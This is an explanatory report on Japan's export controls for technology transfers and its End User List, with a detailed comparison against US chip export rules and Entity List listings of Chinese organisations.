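The report starts a discussion between METI and the firm. According to METI's outline, the scheme is meant to protect technology, not to stop transfers. METI can warn the firm about its partner and describe how other companies lost technology. It can advise the firm to keep its most important know-how out of the deal, change the terms or take a different share in the joint venture. It can also consider subsidies or regulatory changes, since a firm in financial trouble may feel it has to sell its technology.

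If the discussion does not resolve METI's concerns, METI can send an inform notice requiring the firm to get a licence for the transfer. METI can also use a notice to attach conditions to a deal it is willing to allow. In October 2024, METI amended the rule on notices so that it can act on a risk of military use that may arise only some time after the transfer. The amended rule gives METI more freedom than the rule for goods does, but METI must still have a concern about weapons.

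METI aims to decide within 30 days of the report, although some cases may take longer. METI's published answers do not require firms to wait 30 days before signing, although according to 观察者网's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次还怕吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, they must wait at least that long. A cautious firm will probably wait anyway, because if it signs first, METI could require a licence for a transfer it has already promised to make.

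A firm that fails to report usually receives guidance first. If it ignores the guidance or the case is serious, the maximum penalty is six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. The penalties for transferring technology without a required licence are much heavier, at up to seven years in prison and, for a company, a fine of 700 million yen or more.

#### The extension of August 2026

METI added five technologies in June 2025 and four in January 2026, mostly for batteries, displays and other products outside chipmaking. It made a larger addition on 16 August 2026. Hamamoto counts eight new items, for a total of 27, while 观察者网 groups them into five technologies.

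Three of the eight concern chips and electronics. Two of these are for solder resist, an insulating layer that keeps solder off the wrong parts of a circuit board or chip package. One covers solder resist film for circuit boards, and the other covers liquid solder resist for semiconductor manufacturing. A METI answer from April 2025 still described solder resist as outside the scheme, so firms that rely on that answer could miss the new duty.

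The third entry covers substrates and crystals of gallium nitride, a semiconductor that handles higher voltages and frequencies than silicon. Chipmakers use it in chargers, data-centre power supplies, 5G equipment and radar. The entry applies to material with a resistivity of 0.01 ohm-centimetres or less, which suits lasers and power devices. The Wassenaar list already covers gallium nitride with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres, which suits radar chips.

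Japanese firms hold 96 percent of the market for gallium nitride substrates, according to Japanese government figures cited by 观察者网, and have held as much as 91.7 percent of the market for solder resist. These shares fit METI's aim of protecting technologies in which Japan leads. Permanent magnets, another addition, fit that aim less well because Japan made only 4 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets in 2024, though 观察者网 argues that Japan still has an advantage in magnet composition and processing. The remaining items concern perovskite solar cells, the lasers used to make them, and materials for X-ray detectors.

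The duty to report applies to every country outside Group A and does not by itself block any transfer, though 观察者网 presents the additions as export controls against China. According to the Thai news site RYT9, Kyodo News reported on 8 December 2026 that Japan plans to add six more technologies on 30 January 2027, including some for producing electric-car batteries and chipmaking equipment.

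## What does a place on Japan's End User List do?

An exporter can still sell to an organisation on the End User List, but needs a METI licence for goods outside the control list unless it is evident that the buyer will not use them for weapons. The US Entity List is stricter because BIS usually presumes that it will refuse a licence. Japan also has no ownership rule, whereas in September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to firms at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. BIS has suspended that extension until 10 January 2027.

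### The steps for an exporter

METI sets out the legal effect in a cover notice to the list. The current notice has applied since 9 October 2025. An exporter of unlisted goods or technology takes these steps:

1. Find out who will use the goods or technology, and check whether that name is on the list. The list includes aliases. In the December 2023 edition, METI gave 14 for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.
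2. If the name is there, treat the user as one that develops weapons or has done so in the past. The exporter needs no other evidence.
3. Decide whether the use and the terms of the sale make it evident that the goods will not help anyone develop, make or use weapons.
4. If so, export without a licence. If not, apply to METI.

The listing matters at the second step. METI (2025) says that if an exporter learns from press reports that a Chinese customer makes conventional weapons, this knowledge alone does not trigger the check on the user. A listing does, so METI can trigger the check for every exporter by adding a name to the list.

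METI judges an exporter by the information held anywhere in the company at the time of shipment. If the sales department had a document that triggered the check, the export was illegal even if the compliance department found the document only after shipment. Information that first reaches the company after shipment does not make the export illegal.

The exemption for Group A countries depends on the final destination, so goods that only pass through such a country on their way to China are not exempt (METI, 2025).

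METI (2025) also tells exporters to check unlisted customers for signs that they work on weapons. Removal from the list means only that METI's concern has eased to some extent. The list includes trading companies and even libraries, because a weapons programme can use a harmless-looking organisation to buy goods.

### When is a civilian use evident?

The exporter makes this decision itself, using METI's 20-point guideline. The guideline covers the buyer's explanation of the use and warning signs such as an unusually large order for spare parts, a strange shipping route, very generous payment terms or excessive secrecy. If the buyer will install the goods in or next to a military site, the exporter must have no information that casts doubt on the stated use. A buyer who will not discuss the final use fails this point.

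Some answers create a presumption against the buyer, which the exporter can rebut. METI lets companies decide how to do this, but tells them to follow their internal rules and keep the documents they based their decision on. It also accepts that new companies have little business history, so a lack of history alone does not make a start-up's order suspicious.

Exporters can normally rely on information they receive in the ordinary course of business, such as contracts, brochures and replies to questions. METI recommends commercial databases but does not require them.

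For listed buyers specifically, the guideline requires that the exporter have no document or message stating that the buyer will put the goods to military use, and that the exporter compare the goods with the weapon category beside the buyer's name.

### What the weapon categories are for

METI marks each organisation with one or more weapon categories: nuclear, biological, chemical, missile and, since October 2025, conventional. The exporter uses its product's characteristics and METI's published examples of sensitive goods to work out which kind of weapon the product could help to make.

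If the product and the buyer share a category other than conventional weapons, the exporter has to apply for a licence. A company that wants to sell goods useful for missiles to a buyer listed for missiles cannot rely on the buyer's assurance that the use is civilian. If the categories differ, the exporter still has to consider the rest of the guideline.

If the buyer is listed for conventional weapons concerns and the product is a specified good, such as an ordinary chip, the exporter must check the guideline again before deciding whether it needs a licence. For this check it must use "all available documents and other information", not only what it received in the ordinary course of business. It needs a licence if any concern about conventional weapons remains.

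For example, METI lists Nanjing University of Science and Technology only for conventional weapons, so a company exporting ordinary processors there has to make the wider search. METI lists the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China for chemical weapons and missiles, so a company exporting the same processors there has to consider whether they raise a concern about either.

### What changed in October 2025

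METI's previous notice, issued in January 2025, covered only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, so the list had no category for a company that made only tanks or artillery. METI added one to support the new checks on buyers of specified goods.

The new notice leaves some doubt about which checks apply to goods outside the specified group. METI did not separate the entries by category, so on a literal reading any listed name triggers the checks for all kinds of weapons. An exporter selling a wafer inspection tool to a buyer listed only for conventional weapons would then have to work through the guideline, but not the wider search. But METI's April 2025 flow chart for the conventional-weapons checks ends immediately for goods outside the specified group. A cautious exporter would use the guideline or ask METI.

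A listing also rules out the special general bulk licence that METI offers for sales of specified goods to some Asian armed forces.

### How it differs from the US Entity List

The table compares the two lists as they stand in December 2026.

| | End User List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for listing | A concern about weapons that METI cannot dispel | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests |
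| Goods covered | Goods and technology outside the control list, except food and timber | Items subject to US rules, as specified in each entry |
| Licence policy | No licence if a non-weapons use is evident; otherwise METI decides case by case | BIS generally presumes refusal |
| Reach | Exports from Japan and transfers of technology | Exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country |
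| Subsidiaries | Not covered unless METI lists them | Not covered unless BIS lists them, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |

The grounds in the table's second column come from the US regulations in eCFR's *Control Policy* (2026). They are broad enough for BIS to list a civilian chipmaker without linking it to a particular weapon, whereas METI can list an organisation only over a concern about weapons.

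If a Chinese company imports a Japanese tool and later resells it to an organisation on the End User List, the resale does not need a METI licence under the list. But if a tool is subject to US rules, reselling it within China to a company on the Entity List can require a BIS licence, even if both parties are Chinese.

The two governments also treat ignorance differently. METI bases the duty on documents and messages the exporter has. BIS can hold a company liable for supplying an organisation on the Entity List even if the company did not know who the customer was, though it considers knowledge when setting the penalty.

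### Is the Japanese list too weak?

Critics said Japan's list was less effective than the American one because Japan only urges caution about exports to listed organisations, while the United States bans them in principle, according to the Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*, an article about the December 2023 revision. They also said Japan's list was much shorter and omitted some military organisations. Japanese companies complained that METI gave some Chinese and North Korean names only in English.

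An export control officer at a machine-tool component maker wanted METI to list any organisation under even slight suspicion. Screening a customer can take months, and the company may lose the order in the meantime. Heigo Sato, an export control specialist at Takushoku University, suggested that METI set up a special unit to analyse the information.

METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) describes the list as a source of information that makes catch-all control more effective, and says it "is not an embargo list". METI has also told exporters that it does not intend to require licences for goods that carry no risk of diversion to weapons.

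The criticism is right about the likely result of a licence application, but "urges caution" understates the law. An exporter that ships to a listed buyer without a licence breaks the law unless a non-weapons use is evident. The greater weakness is that the exporter decides whether such a use is evident, so METI may never learn of the sale. The conventional-weapons entries of October 2025 partly address the complaint that the list omits military organisations.

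### The US Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can try to avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. BIS addressed this with the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the list had previously not covered unnamed companies, however close their ties to a listed one.

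A listed company's foreign offices could fall outside the controls. For example, a Malaysian sales office of a Chinese company listed under China was covered only if BIS also listed the office or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

The new rule applied the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent, in any country. It covered organisations on the Entity List, a separate list of military end users and part of the US Treasury's sanctions list. The lawyers Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson (2025), in *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, describe how to count ownership:

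- **Stakes add up.** If one listed organisation owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the rule applies.
- **Indirect ownership counts.** Suppose a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third. The restrictions pass to the second company and then to the third, although the listed company's economic share of the third is only 25 percent.
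- **The strictest restrictions apply.** If a listed military end user owns 45 percent of a company and an Entity List organisation owns 10 percent, the company faces the Entity List restrictions.

BIS has marked some Huawei companies on the Entity List so that US rules also cover certain foreign-made goods. If listed organisations together own at least half of a customer, and one of those Huawei companies holds even a small part of that share, a Japanese exporter could need a BIS licence to supply the customer with a Japanese-made product.

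BIS also made exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed shareholder but cannot determine the size of the stake must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping. A significant minority stake does not trigger the restrictions by itself, but it calls for closer checks.

Kaniecki and colleagues say that the rule took effect immediately. A temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates until 1 December 2025, including those to affiliates in Japan and other mostly friendly countries and to certain joint ventures with companies from those countries. In its press release, BIS instead gave a general starting date 60 days after publication, probably because of this licence.

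#### The suspension

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, before the temporary licence ran out. According to the Chinese account that CISTEC (2025) reproduced, the United States had agreed at trade talks in Kuala Lumpur in October to suspend the rule for a year, and China had agreed to do the same with export controls it had announced on 9 October.

The US suspension of its expanded end-user controls for affiliates was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce. China matched it on 9 November by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls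 on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

In December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but the restrictions on organisations that BIS has named still apply. The rule will return in January unless BIS changes it or extends the suspension again. BIS plans to consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking.

### Subsidiaries under the Japanese rules

Under METI's notice, the only test is whether the user's name is on the list, and each legal entity counts as a separate user. There is no ownership threshold and no duty to trace shareholders.

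An exporter can therefore sell without a licence to a customer it knows is a subsidiary of a listed company, if nothing else raises a concern. METI does not ask the exporter to work through the 20-point guideline unless a document or message has triggered the check on the user. But the exporter must establish who will use the goods. If the subsidiary is buying for its listed parent, the parent is the user and the listing applies.

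### An example: one tool and two buyers

A Japanese firm could sell the unlisted wafer inspection tool from the earlier example to either of two Chinese chipmakers, both of which plan to use it to make civilian chips. Company A is only on the End User List, in the missile category. Company B is only on the Entity List, for all items subject to US rules.

| Buyer | Licence from METI? | Licence from BIS? |
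|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes, unless the civilian use is evident and the tool raises no missile concern | Not because of the Entity List |
| Company B | Not because of the End User List | Yes, if the tool is subject to US rules; BIS would usually refuse |
| A separate firm, 60 percent owned by Company A | Not because of its owner | Not because of its owner |
| A separate firm, 60 percent owned by Company B | Not because of its owner | Not while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |

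A Japanese firm selling the tool to Company B needs a BIS licence if the tool contains enough controlled American parts or falls under a foreign direct product rule. Otherwise, the Entity List does not affect the sale, and the firm can ship the tool without a licence from either government as long as no other check raises a concern.

Other US controls may still apply to Company A. US regulations restrict some sales for military use or chip production, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

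METI has published the End User List since 2002 but added the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, only in December 2023. The United States had listed the laboratory in 1997. Until METI added it, a Japanese exporter checking the End User List would not have found the laboratory, although the exporter still needed a licence if its own documents showed that the goods were for nuclear weapons. A Nikkei investigation found signs that the laboratory had used Japanese machine tools.

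## Which Chinese organisations did Japan add to the End User List?

METI revised the End User List three times between December 2023 and October 2025. The Chinese organisations it added include the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, missile and radar institutes, two universities, some electronics firms and a growing number of companies in Hong Kong. A few are chip firms that belong to state defence groups. The leading Chinese chip companies, such as SMIC and Huawei, are almost certainly not on the list.

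### The three revisions

| In force from | Total entries | Net increase | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | 706 | 36 | 101 | 8 |
| 5 February 2025 | 748 | 42 | about 113 | about 17 |
| 9 October 2025 | 835 | 87 | about 127 | about 23 |

The first total comes from METI's December 2023 announcement, the second from its *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025), and the third from a similarly titled announcement in September 2025. Each edition of the list covers 15 countries and regions.

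The 2025 figures for mainland China and Hong Kong are estimates based on METI's entry numbers, which run in a single sequence, country by country and roughly in alphabetical order. The Beijing Institute of Technology was the 20th mainland entry in 2023 and is now number 494. If it is still the 20th, the mainland section starts at 475. Zibo Shenbo Machinelectronics, at or near the end of the section, is number 601, so the section has about 127 entries. The same method gives about 23 for Hong Kong, almost three times as many as in 2023.

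Most of the list's growth in 2025 was outside China. The Russian section appears to have almost doubled over the two revisions, from 53 entries to about 100, which fits METI's concern about Russia's purchases of weapons parts.

METI usually revises the list about once a year, according to the Daily Mirror, but it skipped 2024. Its January 2025 notice directly repealed the one from December 2023. METI probably didn't revise the list in 2026 either, at least until early November. Hamamoto's guide, updated on 6 November 2026, still tells exporters to check their customers against the list of 835 and mentions no later edition.

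### December 2023: the nuclear weapons laboratory

METI removed five organisations in Iran and Hong Kong in this revision, and the total still rose by 36, so it must have added 41. Only seven of those were in China. The most important was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

METI's list gives 16 other names for CAEP. Most are institutes within it, such as the Southwest Institute of Fluid Physics and the High Power Laser Laboratory in Shanghai. An institute may order equipment in its own name, so an exporter that searched only for CAEP would miss it.

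Of the 101 mainland Chinese entries on METI's full December 2023 list, 91 are in the missile category, some of them also in other categories. Nine are listed only for nuclear weapons and one, an institute of military microbiology, only for biological weapons.

By type, the mainland entries fall roughly into these groups:

- **Research institutes.** There are 23, mostly parts of the state space, missile, aviation and defence electronics groups. They work on rocket engines, guidance, radar and similar technology.
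- **Universities.** The seven include Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the National University of Defense Technology.
- **Traders.** About 20 entries have words such as "trading" or "import and export" in their names. METI also lists six companies in Dandong, a city on the North Korean border, and four of these are among the traders.
- **Manufacturers and others.** This group of about 50 includes makers of graphite, composites, gas cylinders, trucks and electronics, as well as companies whose names reveal little about their business.

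All eight Hong Kong companies are in the missile category. They include electronics suppliers and a logistics firm.

Japanese companies complained, with good reason, that METI gave some names only in English. About a third of the mainland Chinese entries on the December 2023 list had no name in Chinese characters. Searching by English name is unreliable because one Chinese name can have several English spellings. For example, METI gives both "A-One" and "Aiwen" for one alloy company in Suzhou.

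### February 2025: more companies in Hong Kong

The 42 additional entries came from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Japan* (2025), a record in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures. Judging by the numbering, about a dozen were probably in mainland China and about nine in Hong Kong, so Chinese organisations made up around half of the increase.

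METI's End User List included seven Chinese universities in 2023 and nine in October 2025. METI added both of the new ones in the later revision and none in the earlier one.

### October 2025: 21 Chinese additions

METI published its next revision on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 9 October, when the new checks on conventional weapons began. A bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre compared the new list with the previous one and found 21 Chinese additions and two removals. It named the additions but not the two companies removed.

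METI must have added at least 89 organisations for a net increase of 87, so Chinese organisations account for a little under a quarter of the additions. The table groups them by type, based partly on their names.

| Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, radar and other research institutes | 5 | Second Academy of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC); 14th and 28th research institutes of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC); Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics; Nanjing Fiberglass Research and Design Institute |
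| Universities | 2 | Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics; Nanjing University of Science and Technology |
| Chip and electronics firms | 4 | CETC Chip Technology; Chengdu RML Technology; Shvabe Opto-Electronics; Sinno Electronics |
| Other companies in the mainland section | 4 | Chengdu Jingxin Technology; Grun Group; GuangZhou Ausay Technology; Zibo Shenbo Machinelectronics |
| Companies in the Hong Kong section | 6 | Bright Shore; BTW International; China Chlorate Tech; Cloud Element; TAS Technology; Win Key |

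The Shenzhen bulletin also places Grun Group and Sinno Electronics in Hong Kong, although METI lists them under mainland China. By the bulletin's classification, eight of the 21 are Hong Kong companies. Several have names that don't indicate what they sell, which is common among trading companies. The list is most useful for identifying companies like these, because an exporter would otherwise have little reason to suspect them.

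The research institutes are much better known. CASIC's Second Academy develops air-defence missiles. CETC's 14th institute specialises in radar and its 28th in command systems. The Changchun institute works on precision optics and has taken part in China's research on EUV lithography, so its listing could also affect chipmaking.

METI had already listed other parts of the same groups. The December 2023 edition included CETC's 10th, 20th and 54th institutes and three institutes of CASIC's Third Academy. It had no entry for CETC as a whole; METI has to name such bodies one by one. Similarly, Shvabe Opto-Electronics, in Shenzhen, shares its name with an optics group owned by Rostec, the Russian state defence company, which was on the list by December 2023.

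METI also added the conventional weapons category to the entries for six of the seven Chinese universities listed in 2023, according to Kyoto University's extract from METI's October edition. The exception is the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Of the two new universities, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics is listed for missiles, nuclear weapons and conventional weapons, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology is listed only for conventional weapons.

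METI gave Chinese names more consistently this time. Of the 15 additions in the mainland section, 14 have one, but none of the six in the Hong Kong section does.

### Does the list name China's leading chip firms?

Almost certainly not. Six companies are especially important to China's efforts to make advanced chips:

- SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker;
- Huawei, which designs AI processors;
- YMTC and CXMT, which make memory chips;
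- SMEE, which makes lithography machines;
- Naura, which makes other chipmaking tools.

None of these companies appears in the December 2023 edition or among the 21 additions of September 2025. The February 2025 additions received less attention, but the listing of any of these companies would have been important news for Japanese toolmakers. Hamamoto's guide for chip exporters, which covers the list, mentions no such entry.

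METI lists some smaller chip organisations. The December 2023 edition includes Hebei Sinopack Electronics, which makes ceramic packages for chips, and, in the missile category, the 771 Research Institute of the state space group CASC, also known as the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute. METI added CETC Chip Technology in October 2025. The 771 institute and CETC Chip Technology both belong to state groups that supply the armed forces.

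For comparison, METI listed Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, in December 2023, along with the chipmakers Angstrem and Angstrem-T, all in the missile category. It listed Milandr, a Russian chip designer, in the nuclear category. METI is therefore willing to list a country's main chipmakers if it sees a link to weapons.

METI's list also includes large Chinese companies with civilian customers, such as the engine maker Weichai Power, the nuclear power company China General Nuclear, and Shanghai Aircraft Manufacturing, which builds passenger jets. Size, industry or civilian business alone cannot explain why SMIC and the other five are absent.

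The simplest explanation for the absence of SMIC and Huawei is that METI uses the list to warn exporters about possible weapons work, not to slow Chinese chipmaking. METI does not publish its reasons for individual decisions, so it is unclear whether it looked for a weapons link at either company and found none, or preferred not to list such important customers of Japanese industry.

A missing name is not a clearance, since a sale to an unlisted company can still need a licence, as METI reminds exporters.

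### The 140 US listings of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and issued new controls on chipmaking tools. Most of the organisations were Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and firms that invest in the chip industry. They included companies in the Naura group and the chipmakers SwaySure, SiEn and PST. BIS added them because it thought they were helping China make its own advanced chips, which it sees as a military risk.

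Japan's list includes few, if any, of the 140 organisations that the United States listed. METI's next revision, on 31 January 2025, came less than two months after the American listing and added only about 21 organisations in mainland China and Hong Kong. Even if all of them had come from the American list, METI would have adopted about 15 percent of the 140. The true share is probably close to zero, because the Japanese list then covered only missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

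In its September 2025 revision, METI added no company from the Naura group and no commercial chip factory. The only addition with "chip" in its name was CETC Chip Technology. The mainland China section of the December 2023 edition contains no recognisable maker of chipmaking tools, so Japan had not acted against such companies before the United States did.

In October 2025, a US House of Representatives committee published a report that, according to the Shenzhen bulletin's summary, identified five Chinese companies as major customers of the world's leading toolmakers: SMIC, YMTC, SwaySure, SiEn and PST. The US government considers all five serious security threats, according to the same summary. None of them is in the December 2023 edition of Japan's End User List or among the September 2025 additions.

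### Names on both lists

The two governments agree more often about missile and military electronics organisations, but METI has tended to list them later. BIS listed CAEP 26 years before METI did. It added CASIC's Second Academy and CETC's 14th institute to the Entity List in August 2018, seven years before METI listed them. It listed Sinno Electronics in June 2022 for supplying Russia's military, more than three years before METI did.

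The lack of a conventional-weapons category probably explains part of the delay for organisations such as the radar institute, but it does not explain the delay for CAEP, because the Japanese list has covered nuclear weapons since 2002.

The American list is also much longer. In December 2023 it had about 600 Chinese entries, compared with 101 on Japan's, according to the Daily Mirror, although the two governments count differently. METI has since added about 40 entries in mainland China and Hong Kong, too few to change the comparison much.

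BIS added another 26 organisations and three addresses on 8 October 2025, the day before METI's new edition took effect. Of these 29 entries, 19 were in China (including Hong Kong), nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. None of the 19 was among METI's 21 additions.

The two rounds nevertheless had similar targets. BIS was trying to stop the supply of American electronic components for drones used by Iran and armed groups it supports. Most of the Chinese companies it named were distributors and technology firms, including the Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor. METI's additions also include several obscure companies in Hong Kong. The lack of overlap between the two rounds is therefore weak evidence that METI and BIS disagreed, especially as METI published its list nine days before BIS acted.

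The American restrictions apply to any company that uses one of the three Hong Kong addresses, even if BIS has never named it. This makes it harder for a trader to escape them by closing one company and opening another in the same office. The full December 2023 edition of METI's list has columns for names, aliases and weapon categories but not addresses, so a new company with a new name would not be on it.

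### China's protest

China's commerce ministry protested on 29 September 2025, the day METI published the revision. *China opposes inclusion of Chinese companies on Japan's export control list* (Jiang, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said Japan had listed the companies without a factual basis and harmed businesses in both countries. The ministry demanded that Japan stop at once.

The spokesperson welcomed the removal of the two Chinese companies, saying it was in both countries' interest. China offered to talk more with Japan so that METI could remove others. This suggests that Beijing thought some individual listings were negotiable, even though it rejected the listings as a whole.

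The complaint about missing facts is partly justified. METI names the category of weapon that concerns it but gives no evidence, so neither the company nor an outside observer can check the decision. BIS at least publishes a short reason for its additions, as it did for the drone suppliers in October 2025. But Hamamoto points out that being on METI's list is not a finding of guilt.

In February 2026, China put 20 Japanese organisations on a restricted list of its own and another 20 on a watch list, according to its commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026).

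## Which US chip controls did Japan not copy?

Japan has copied most of the US list of chipmaking tools, but none of the US rules that restrict ordinary goods and services based on which factory will use them. It has no ban on supplying advanced chip factories in China, no special limits on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers, and no published policy of refusing licences for China. It also has no equivalent of the January 2025 US rule for contract chipmakers.

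Some of the American rules bind Japanese firms anyway, because they cover foreign-made goods that contain enough American content or were made with American technology. In December 2024, BIS extended US licensing to many more foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted most exports from Japan. Japanese law is usually the only limit on those exports.

### Supplies to advanced chip factories

An exporter needs a US licence for any item subject to US export rules if it knows that a factory in China produces advanced chips and will use the item to develop or make chips. The item does not have to be on the US control list, so the rule can cover an ordinary pump or a drum of cleaning fluid.

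Advanced chips include logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM. BIS used to define advanced DRAM by the spacing of its features. Chipmakers could avoid that definition by redesigning the memory cells or stacking them, so in December 2024 BIS switched to the area of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. It adjusted the definition again a month later.

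If an exporter does not know how advanced a factory is, the exporter still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US list, according to the July 2026 text on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. BIS treats a building that makes older chips as advanced if it is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, unless the exporter can show otherwise. The rule does not cover assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level. Since December 2024 it has also covered software for designing advanced chips that a factory in China will make.

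Japan did not copy the US control on supplying unlisted items to factories that make advanced chips. A Japanese firm may sell unlisted tools, wafers and photoresist to a factory it knows makes such chips, unless Japan's catch-all rules or US rules apply.

### Repairs to installed tools

A factory that can no longer buy new tools still needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers to keep running any tools it already owns. American suppliers need a licence to send parts or software to an advanced Chinese factory, just as they do for a new machine.

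BIS has added several warning signs for companies that service tools. One is a request to maintain a tool altered for a more advanced use since its export. Another is a request from a new customer for a service that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List. The supplier must resolve any doubts these signs raise before doing the work.

BIS also requires the same licence for a software key as for the software it unlocks. If BIS adds a factory to the Entity List after the factory has bought a program, the supplier needs a licence to renew the factory's key.

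Japan appears to have no rule that restricts repairs because of the kind of chips a factory makes. A visiting engineer can repair an unlisted tool at an advanced factory in China without a METI licence, unless the catch-all rules apply. However, a Japanese company may need a licence to send a spare part for a listed etching machine or teach the customer's staff to maintain it.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

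China can also respond to export controls by making its own chipmaking tools. US rules therefore require a licence for any item on the US control list that a company in China will use to develop or produce chipmaking equipment or its components.

The rule also applies to parts that pass through other countries. If a factory in Malaysia builds an American sensor into a vacuum valve for a Chinese company's etching machine, the sensor's exporter may need a licence even though it ships only to Malaysia. Until December 2024, BIS limited the rule to equipment for the front end of chipmaking, where the circuits are formed on the wafer. It removed this limit because suppliers found it hard to distinguish front-end equipment from other chipmaking equipment, and buyers could divert parts from one to the other.

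There is an exception when companies based in the United States or partner countries have parts made in China. A temporary licence lets their suppliers receive some of the less sensitive items. Under the December 2024 rule, the licence runs until 31 December 2026.

The Entity List adds a stricter limit for particular toolmakers. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) named 140 organisations. It requires a licence to send anything subject to US rules to companies such as Naura and Piotech, with a presumption of refusal. CISTEC says more than 100 of the 140 make chipmaking tools. One of the 140, Kingsemi Japan K.K., is a Chinese-owned company in Japan.

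A Japanese supplier faces much looser rules. It needs a METI licence for a part on the control list, but it can generally sell standard valves, pumps, motors and robots to a Chinese toolmaker without one. Knowing that the toolmaker is developing a machine to replace a restricted Japanese one does not create a licence requirement.

This gap could matter more over time than the missing limits on factories, because a good supply of components can help a Chinese company make hundreds of machines, while a spare part keeps one machine running.

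### What US citizens may do

BIS also restricts the work of US citizens and permanent residents abroad, even if the goods have no connection to the United States. They need a licence to approve or deliver a shipment to an advanced factory owned by a Chinese company, or to service the goods there. The same applies to shipments of the most sensitive chipmaking tools to any buyer in China. Clerical work, such as booking freight or preparing invoices, is exempt.

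The rule's exclusions matter more to Japanese companies than the rule itself. It does not apply to people who work for a company based in the United States or certain partner countries, including Japan, unless a Chinese company owns most of their employer. An American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker can therefore install a Japanese machine at an advanced factory in China without breaching this rule, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese toolmaker.

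The exclusion depends on the employer for each piece of work. A freelance engineer can use it when working for a Japanese company, but not when working for a second client based in China.

The US restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers, but Japan has no similar rule. A Japanese engineer who joins a Chinese chipmaker needs a METI licence to pass on controlled technology, but not to take the job or to use general skills and experience there.

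### The foreign direct product rules of December 2024

The rules above mostly depend on whether an item is subject to US jurisdiction. By late 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chipmaking tools from other countries, including tools that relied on American technology or on chips made with it. It responded with two new foreign direct product rules, which exporters had to follow from 31 December 2024.

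The first, the equipment rule, covers the most sensitive tools if the exporter knows they are going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The second covers a much wider range of tools, including many ordinary ones, but only for certain buyers, which BIS marks with "footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS first marked 16 organisations, nine new to the list and seven already on it, including companies in the SMIC group. It has since extended the footnote 5 rule to unmarked factories in China that make advanced logic chips or DRAM.

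A foreign-made tool of the right type can come under either rule in any of three ways:

- it is the direct product of certain American technology or software;
- the plant that makes it relies on essential equipment that is itself a product of such technology or software;
- it contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

The third test reaches furthest, because almost every modern chipmaking machine has chips in its controls. BIS believes American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume at least one helped make any given chip. An exporter therefore has to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

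For the tools and buyers covered by the new rules, BIS also removed the usual 25 percent allowance for American content, so a single American chip puts a tool under US jurisdiction.

#### The exemption

The exemption removes the licence requirement but leaves the tool subject to US jurisdiction. CISTEC counts 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Under the equipment rule, a company in an exempt country needs no BIS licence unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

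The footnote 5 rule depends on what the goods are, who ships them and from where. CISTEC's December 2024 summary lists sales from Japan to footnote 5 companies among those that need a licence, with "certain exceptions". In the regulations, those exceptions cover most sales that Japanese-owned companies make directly from Japan.

Some US controls still apply to Japanese tools despite the exemption. A machine with more than 25 percent controlled US content is subject to the ordinary US rules. Japanese companies may also need a licence to ship certain tools from a third country or resell them within China. Moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that ordered it does not count as a resale. BIS can notify a company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to US rules and need a licence.

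#### What it left to Japan

For tools on Japan's control list, the exemption leaves METI to approve or refuse the sale. But if a Japanese firm sells an unlisted cleaning tool to an advanced Chinese factory for civilian production, usually neither government reviews the sale.

The exemption might have been a reward for Japan's own controls or a substitute for them. BIS wrote that governments in the exempt countries belong to the multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control" the important tools. This describes their legal powers, not their use of them. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists Bulgaria, Croatia and Iceland among the exempt countries, and none of them is a major producer of chipmaking equipment.

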